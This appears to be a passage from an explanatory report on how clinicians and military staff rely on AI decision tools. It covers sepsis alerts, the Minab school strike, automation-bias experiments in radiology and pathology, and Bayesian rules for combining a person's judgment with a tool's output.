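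This goes too far when a treatment has effects beyond the predicted outcome. If the hospital had instead stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, survival would have been the same and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects. The best test, as the researchers say, is to give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers lack access.

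### When the tool echoes its user

A tool's output can also match a doctor's judgment because its inputs include what the doctor has already done. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose doctors on a ward order antibiotics for 100 of 1,000 patients, and all 20 patients with sepsis are among them. A tool that flags everyone with an order has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 92% and a likelihood ratio of about 12.

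But a patient whose doctor has just ordered antibiotics already has a 20% chance of sepsis. The flag leaves that chance at 20%, because the tool flags every patient with an order. A doctor who treated the flag as new evidence and multiplied the odds by 12 would wrongly arrive at 75%. This kind of double-counting can occur whenever two opinions share evidence. If a real tool uses orders among many other inputs, a flag after an order adds some information, but less than the tool's published accuracy suggests. A low score despite the order is more informative, because the order itself pushes the score up.

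Alert timing is one sign of the problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments that still used the first version. The median warning time was 0 minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts came a median of 1.4 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis at Emory and 7.1 hours before at Michigan. Part of that difference may come from Michigan's much lower threshold, which a worsening patient reaches sooner.

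When Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. When they excluded scores from after doctors first ordered lactate, a blood test used to judge the severity of sepsis, the AUROC dropped to 0.75 under one of the definitions. Some of the model's accuracy after that order may have come from doctors already suspecting sepsis. But patients are also less ill before anyone orders the test, which makes sepsis harder to detect by any method.

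A doctor can make a similar check at the bedside by looking at the score from just before the first order. If the score was already high, the tool had detected signs of illness without using that order. If it jumped only afterwards, it may reflect the doctor's own opinion.

### The broken leg

Sometimes the user has important information that the tool lacks. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits and personality. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate, even if the formula had been more accurate than human judgment in every earlier test.

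The broken leg was not an input to the formula, there is no real doubt about it, and it almost rules out the predicted outcome. Most extra facts are much weaker evidence. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. If a broken leg divides those odds by 500, they fall to 9 to 500, or about 2%. If the professor merely looks tired, and tiredness halves the odds, he still has an 82% chance of going, so his tiredness is a reason to lower the estimate but not to predict that he will stay at home.

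Meehl, who had spent years comparing formulas with clinicians, did not think broken-leg cases were common. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct. Exceptions are easy to find because anyone who examines a person closely will notice something unusual. The model may also have already taken that detail into account, as the sepsis model does with age.

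Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and one of its ten mistakes involves a broken leg. A doctor who overrides only that case is right 91 times. A second doctor overrides that case and nine others that only seem exceptional, but the tool was right in eight of those nine, so the second doctor is right 84 times. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases the user overrides. Finding out whether real users manage this requires data on actual overrides.

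The argument is weaker when departing from the tool only means checking further. A doctor who examines an unflagged patient because something seems off loses a few minutes if the hunch is wrong. The argument is also weaker when the extra fact is easy to verify. In the Kentucky case, proof that Alain Vizcay Osorio had not been at the bank was decisive evidence against the face-recognition match, and recognizing this required no subtle judgment of his character.

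### The school in Minab

A tool can also lack a decisive fact because its inputs are out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

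American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them.

Most of what is public about the error comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources. The reports broadly agree that military records still described the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard after it had become a school, but they differ on how much the software mattered. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public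 information about the school.

In July, three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later gave Bloomberg an account in which the software played a larger part. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some US Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists, whose team had lost staff to cuts, did not assess the site.

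Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if Bloomberg's sources are right, because software can work as intended and still process a wrong record. Albergotti reports that Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

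Official findings had established much less. In May the head of Central Command said the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so Maven's role remained officially unresolved.

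The UN mission published its report in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. News accounts differ on whether the crime it named was an attack on a civilian object or an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring military site, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). That finding does not rule out an outdated record as a cause, since planners can deliberately aim at a building they have misidentified.

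Similar mistakes happened before Maven had this role. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Faster software can still make outdated records more dangerous. If 1% of sites change their use each year and nobody rechecks the records for ten years, about 96 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong. Software that turns those records into recommendations in minutes does not correct them, and it leaves staff less time to do so.

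The school's presence was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, a decisive fact that anyone could have checked with a recent satellite image or an internet search. But a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the military record would have found that they agreed, because the recommendation depended on that record. Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new images with old ones.

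## Why people accept wrong outputs

People sometimes follow a wrong output even when they have the evidence to reject it, as Skitka's students did when they trusted the aid over their gauges. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without the tool.

### Measuring over-reliance

The simplest measure, how often people agree with the tool, is misleading. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a tool is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 63 cases and both wrong in 3, so they will agree in 66 even if the doctor never looks at the tool.

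People who accept a wrong output may have made the same mistake without it, so their acceptance rate alone does not show how often the AI misled them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, read written cases with an AI recommendation that was deliberately wrong about half the time. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. If they would have made the same mistake on their own in 40% of the cases with wrong recommendations, the AI misled them in only about one in ten of those cases. If they would have made none of those mistakes on their own, it misled them in half. The experiment cannot show which is closer, because the clinicians did not give an answer before seeing the recommendation.

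A better method is to ask people for a judgment, show them the output and ask again. Researchers can then count how many correct judgments people abandoned after seeing a wrong output, and how many wrong judgments they corrected after seeing a correct one. The second count matters because a tool that leads to five new errors and corrects twenty is worth having. One drawback is that people may defend an answer they have already given, whereas in practice they often see the output first.

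The other good method is to compare people who have the tool with people who don't, or with their own unaided work from some weeks earlier. This also works when people see the output before making their own judgment, but it cannot show which individual judgments the tool changed, since the same person may judge the same case differently on different days. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

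### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known medical experiment on the subject, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists (who averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine) gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

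These gaps do not measure how many correct judgments the suggestions overturned, because nobody read the mammograms unaided. Correct suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair, and wrong ones probably lowered the second.

Following the suggestions also worked better than the percentages make it seem. If those percentages apply to the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 25 correctly and the most experienced 28 or 29. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 28 correctly. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist had little reason to expect almost a third of the rest to be wrong. But the images contained evidence against the wrong suggestions, and the most experienced radiologists saw it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

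Radiologists in a 2026 study accepted wrong AI recommendations about as often whether they saw them before or after reading the image themselves. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, which involved six breast radiologists and 200 examinations. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a shifted recommendation first, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they saw it after their own reading, they dropped a correct rating in its favour in 34% of cases. This suggests that anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, was not the main cause.

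### Averaging and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Genetic tests that guide cancer treatment can miss a mutation if this percentage is too low. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.

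In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the line to the wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so experts must have abandoned more than 7% of the correct judgments that a wrong AI estimate contradicted. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who says 24% one week might say 26% two weeks later. In another 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one after seeing a correct AI estimate.

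When the output is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards it:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Across all the images, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55. An equal split is the best policy when two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, so these weights alone don't establish the anchoring that Rosbach and colleagues describe. When the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI. But they also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, though less than towards its good ones, and this is stronger evidence of a bias than the weights are.

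The experts had only ten seconds for half the images. The weight they gave the AI's estimates rose from 0.41 without the time limit to 0.48 with it. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgments in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the limit, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the limit and 19 without it. That difference is weak evidence because there were so few cases. Relying more on the AI under time pressure may even have been sensible, since the experts' unaided estimates were also worse when they had to hurry. Under time pressure, their average error was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 points without the AI.

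### Labels that seemed to come true

Accepting a wrong output is easier to excuse when a person cannot discover the mistake. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors the information they needed to discover it. In two experiments, 223 people who said they worked as doctors each decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with an imaginary disease. An AI system had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

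In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labeled "highly sensitive" or "less sensitive". The doctors gave it to 89% of the first group but only 56% of the second. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. The label harmed the "less sensitive" patients, because about 13 of the 30 went untreated and six or seven of those would have recovered with the drug.

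The doctors' own treatment choices made the labels look right. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of the other 30. To detect the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

The drug had no effect in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of patients in one group and 37% in the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively. The correct rating was zero. A doctor who noticed only the treated patients who recovered would have seen about 16 in the first group and 8 in the second.

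Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors may have been sensibly deferring to a system they assumed someone had tested, because the disease was unfamiliar and they had nothing else to rely on. This could explain why the doctors believed the labels, but not why they thought a useless drug worked, since the instructions said its effectiveness was still unproven. The second mistake isn't specific to AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients would recover anyway.

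The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a person, so they cannot show that the AI's involvement mattered. Another experiment suggests it may not have. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors with a favourable view of AI did not follow the labels significantly more than doctors with an unfavourable one.

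### When checking is difficult

People also rely more on advice when they cannot easily check it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this outside medicine with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of a partly hidden aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

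Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Changes were three to four percentage points more common in the harder rounds, where the pictures gave them less information. Telling participants that the adviser had been extensively tested, rather than that testing was still under way, raised the rate by less than two points.

Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. In five practice rounds without a time limit, people averaged 2.65 correct answers, only slightly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that might be more accurate.

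Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure combines changes to right answers with changes to wrong ones, so it does not show which group used the advice best. The estimate for the highest group is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

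*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. The cadets changed 14% of their answers, compared with 23% for 702 civilians of similar age and education in the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. The researchers suggest that military training and knowledge of AI helped. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52%, so they had less need of advice.

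Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones have both killed people in war. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the Patriot missile system's automated identification failed and its crews' procedures favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

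### How a good record discourages checking

The less often a tool is wrong, the more harm each error must do to make checking its outputs worth the effort. If checks catch every error, an error must be about three times as bad as the effort of a check when 30% of outputs are wrong, and 100 times as bad when 1% are. People who check less as a tool proves reliable may therefore be reasoning well. But missing a cancer is far more than 100 times as bad as spending another half-minute on a mammogram, so radiologists should keep checking even a very good tool.

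A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The first ten suggestions in the mammography experiment were correct and may have built trust in the same way, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment cannot show how much they mattered.

Clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Even so, those who trusted one recommendation more tended to trust the next one more. The clinicians rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of the wrong ones. Doubt alone evidently doesn't make people reject an output, perhaps because they have no better answer of their own.

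### Cancers without a flag

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the tool, but only 39% (five or six) with it.

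On 14 healthy women whom the tool wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, which suggests that they did not simply obey its marks. Each mark came with a score from 0 to 100, and the readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. In one example shown by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram as suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the tool, whose highest score for her was 35.

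Both changes could also mean that readers had become less willing to recall anyone. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern across a whole test set. With AI, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. But Sánchez notes that the British readers' eye movements changed only when the tool was wrong, which suggests that a general reluctance to recall was not the cause.

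Those eye movements are some evidence that people search less when a tool finds nothing. When the tool missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. This difference is probably too small to explain the whole loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

Searching less of a mammogram saves effort and improves accuracy when the AI tool marks the right place, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss. In a study by Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms more accurately with AI than without it, according to the Radiological Society of North America. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that they looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast.

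### What experience protects against

Experienced people are usually better at resisting wrong outputs, but how much better depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians written cases of children who might have autism.

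| Response to wrong AI output | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mammogram ratings (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 46% |
| Followed a wrong mammogram category shown first (AuntMinnieEurope) | 42% | 30% |
| Rated a scan clear despite a false aneurysm mark (unaided rate: 63% for both groups) | 23% | 63% |
| Correct autism diagnoses (Leroy and colleagues) | 0% | 67% |

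All four comparisons show a difference in the same direction, but some are based on very few judgments. Judging from the percentages in Leroy and colleagues' study, trainees saw only four wrong suggestions and fully trained clinicians saw six.

Experience helped most with the false aneurysm marks. A mark shows the reader where to look, and someone who has seen many normal vessels can recognise one that merely resembles an aneurysm. When a mark is missing, readers have nothing to direct their attention, and the British readers lost much of their sensitivity despite their years of practice. The physicians who treated a fictitious disease averaged more than ten years in medicine, but the task gave them little chance to use that experience.

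People also can't rely on their own confidence to warn them that an output is wrong. Leroy and colleagues found that clinicians were highly confident both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In the pathology experiment, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI, and experts relied on the AI more in cases where they were more confident in the answer they gave with its help.

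### Error rates in experiments and in practice

One objection to these experiments is that their tools were wrong far more often than those in clinics. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the tool in the British study got nearly half of the test cases wrong. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

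People accept fewer wrong outputs in total when a tool is rarely wrong. If 30% of outputs are wrong and people accept a third of those, they make ten errors in every 100 cases. If only 2% are wrong and people accept the same share, they make fewer than one. But when errors are rare, people have less reason to look for them and less practice at spotting them, so they may accept a larger share than they do in experiments where errors are more common.

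Test sets also change how radiologists read. Half of the examinations used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed cancer, whereas fewer than one in 100 do in ordinary screening. Radiologists working without AI flagged 59% of the examinations in the test, compared with 34% in the original screening. How radiologists read without AI in an experiment is therefore an imperfect guide to how they would read without it in a clinic.

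In actual screening, specialists often reject an AI tool's output. A Stockholm hospital used AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. Doctors recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, according to DOTmed, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. The lower recall rate might be justified if the AI's lone flags were more often false. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers warn that such behaviour may lead trials to underestimate the benefits of AI.

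In a larger example, from Germany's breast screening programme, an AI tool showed an alert when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the tool had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 such alerts, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and 204 of the women concerned had breast cancer. In those cases, the radiologists were right to change their initial judgment to match the AI. Some of the 1,156 alerts they rejected may also have been correct.

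The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial described by Sánchez. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI had not flagged them, more women in the AI group should have been diagnosed between screenings. The rate of these diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers by trusting the AI, but it helped them find more than enough others to compensate.

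## Combining the output with one's own judgment

A doctor who combines a tool's output with her own judgment should change her opinion more when the output is stronger evidence, and less when she has already taken much of that evidence into account.

### The rule for two opinions

Suppose a doctor is examining a patient, and 10% of similar patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. She finds signs that are four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). A tool gives an output with a likelihood ratio of 6. Her evidence alone makes the odds 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The tool's output alone makes them 6 to 9, or 40%.

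If the two opinions are independent, the ratios multiply and the odds become 24 to 9, a probability of 73%. Independent here means that among patients who have the disease, the doctor's opinion gives no clue to the tool's output, and likewise among patients who don't.

Now suppose the tool has already used everything the doctor saw. Her reading then adds nothing, and the right answer is the tool's 40%. If she has instead already used everything behind the tool's output, the right answer is her own 31%. One rule covers all these cases:

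odds after both = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of her reading × likelihood ratio of the output given her reading

Suppose a doctor's opinion alone would multiply the odds of disease by 4, and the tool's output alone would multiply them by 6. Together they multiply the odds by 4 and then by a second factor, which is how many times more often the tool gives this output to patients with the disease than to those without it, among patients about whom she had the same opinion. This factor is 6 if her opinion and the output are independent given whether the patient has the disease. It is 1.5 if the tool has used everything she saw, because her opinion then adds nothing to the output, and 4 × 1.5 = 6. It is 1 if she has used everything the tool did.

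Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. In this example it produces 73% when the right answer may be 40%. It can also move a person in the wrong direction. Suppose the tool gives a probability of 20%, twice the base rate, for a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the tool has used everything the doctor saw, she should come down from 31% to 20%. If she instead multiplies the likelihood ratios, she gets even odds and goes up to 50%, higher than either opinion.

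Agreement between independent opinions is especially valuable when a disease is rare. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a tool each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, and flags from both mean 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same image, the probability stays close to 6.5%. A doctor whose opinion matches the tool's should therefore ask what evidence the tool used that she did not.

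### A tool better than most radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals combine an AI tool's output with their own judgment. They asked 227 radiologists to give probabilities for findings on the chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. The tool, CheXpert, is a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It also gives a probability for each finding.

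The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the tool's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the tool does not use. Some radiologists read the same X-rays both with and without the tool, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's two opinions. About half of these radiologists had at least two weeks between readings, to let them forget the case. The others read each case first without the tool and then with it.

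No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so the researchers used the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with experts, who could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The tool had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the tool's output with a radiologist's unaided opinion raised the AUROC to 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions contained information that the tool's output did not.

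Seeing the tool's probabilities moved their own 18% closer to the tool's, but on average no closer to the panel's verdict. Seeing the clinical history moved their probabilities 4% closer to that verdict.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the tool's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Access also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

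Giving the tool too little weight cannot explain the losses, because a person who adjusts her answer in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer than she was before. She ends up further away only if she adjusts too far or in the wrong direction.

### Under-weighting and double-counting

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the ideal rule with adjustable weights:

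log odds with the tool = b × log likelihood ratio of the output + d × log odds without the tool

An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio of the output given her own reading. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it used the likelihood ratio that would be right if the two opinions were independent. The radiologists gave the tool's evidence about a quarter of its full weight, and they ignored the overlap between its opinion and their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

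If we apply these weights to the doctor whose own reading gave 31%, and again assume that the tool has used everything she saw, an output of 1% lowers her estimate to 21%, which is still much too high but an improvement. An output of 20% raises her estimate to 38%, which is further from the right answer than her original estimate. A confident output far below the base rate moves her in the right direction even if she misjudges its strength. A middling output can be above the base rate and still be a reason to lower her estimate, but she will miss this if she ignores the overlap between the tool's evidence and her own.

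The data show the same pattern. In 22.5% of readings, the tool's output pointed one way on its own and the other way once combined with the radiologist's own opinion. In those readings, access to the tool moved radiologists about 4 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In another 25.1%, treating the output as independent evidence gave a shift in the right direction and not too far, and access brought radiologists 9.5 points closer. In the rest, the shift was in the right direction but potentially too large, and access moved radiologists about 3 points further away.

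If radiologists kept these habits, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the tool alone or to a radiologist alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists should handle only about half of cases, mostly without seeing the tool's output, even if a missed finding were extremely harmful. That calculation is specific to CheXpert, a tool from 2019, and to radiologists who were new to it. A better tool would probably handle more cases alone, and combining the two would make more sense if radiologists learned to use the tool well.

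Some radiologists did use the tool better than others. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data for all 15 findings that the tool covered, counting any probability above 50% as a yes. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the tool and 90.6% with it, so errors fell by about 5%. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the tool. Among those whose confidence was equally well matched, the less accurate gained more. For a typical difference between radiologists in either trait, the gain differed by well under one percentage point, and these are only correlations. They make sense, because using advice well requires knowing when one's own opinion is weak.

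It is debatable whether people follow any weighted version of the ideal rule. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then told them only which answer was more likely, and they could revise their estimates. Participants revised most when the advice contradicted a confident opinion and hardly at all when it agreed with one.

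A rule based on log odds predicts instead that people with extreme opinions will move least, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80% but raises 2% only to about 8%. This rule fitted the 60,252 revisions worse than two alternatives. In one alternative, people move part of the way towards the nearest opinion consistent with the advice, and don't move if their opinion is already consistent with it.

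These participants were amateurs who saw only a recommendation, while the radiologists saw a probability, so the two groups may have reasoned differently. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are best read as describing the radiologists' average behavior. Access to the tool helped when its output was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. That finding doesn't depend on the weights, because it comes from comparing readings with and without the tool.

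### When a person, a tool or both do best

Amin and colleagues offer a more general account of when access to a tool helps. For squared error and some related measures of loss, they prove that

gain from access = value the tool adds − penalty for misuse

The value of an output is the improvement that an ideal user with the same prior knowledge as the actual user would get from it. The penalty is the average gap between the actual user's decisions and the ideal user's. Access to the output does harm whenever the penalty is larger than the value.

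To work out when that happens, they imagine a person estimating an unknown quantity from a large pool of clues. The person has some of the clues and the tool uses some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the tool's clues that the person already has. The person neglects this overlap but otherwise reasons perfectly. Let t be the precision of the background knowledge (one divided by its variance), h the precision of the person's evidence and a that of the tool's. The average squared errors are then

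person alone: 1 / (t + h)

tool alone: 1 / (t + a)

person with tool: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = t + h + a

The term 2λa / T² is the loss due to overlap. It is zero when the tool's clues are all new to the person. The table applies the formulas to an overlap of 60%, with t and h both equal to 1. Its last column shows the results for an ideal user who allows for the overlap.

| Precision of the tool's evidence | Person alone | Tool alone | Person with tool | Ideal user with tool |
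|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak tool makes the person's judgment slightly worse, because the harm from double-counting outweighs what the tool adds. When the tool's evidence is as good as the person's, combining the two works better than using either alone. When the tool's evidence is 50% better than the person's, using the tool alone works best.

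When the overlap is below 50%, a person with access to the tool always does better than she would alone, although a strong enough tool does better still by itself. Above a higher limit, 75% in this example, combining the two is never the best choice. Whichever of the two has the better evidence should then decide alone.

When a hospital considers a tool, the overlap between the tool's evidence and the clinician's is as important as the tool's accuracy. A radiologist who sees only an X-ray has mostly the same evidence as software that reads the same X-ray. A doctor who has examined a patient and talked to the family has much less overlap with a tool that uses only laboratory values, so that tool could be more useful to her than the X-ray software is to the radiologist, even if both are equally accurate.

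Amin and colleagues conclude that as tools improve, letting them decide alone will eventually work better than giving them to people. This follows from their assumption that people never learn to allow for the overlap. In their model, an ideal user with access to the tool never does worse than the tool alone, but her time costs money, and the last row of the table shows that she would improve on a strong tool only slightly. The model also leaves out the low weight that radiologists gave to CheXpert's output, which limits the harm from a weak tool but loses more of the benefit of a strong one.

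### Beating the person and beating both

To find out whether a tool helps its doctors, a hospital should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. To decide whether a doctor should be involved at all, the hospital also needs to know how well the tool performs alone. Complementarity, where a person and a tool together do better than either alone, is a much harder standard to meet than improving on the person.

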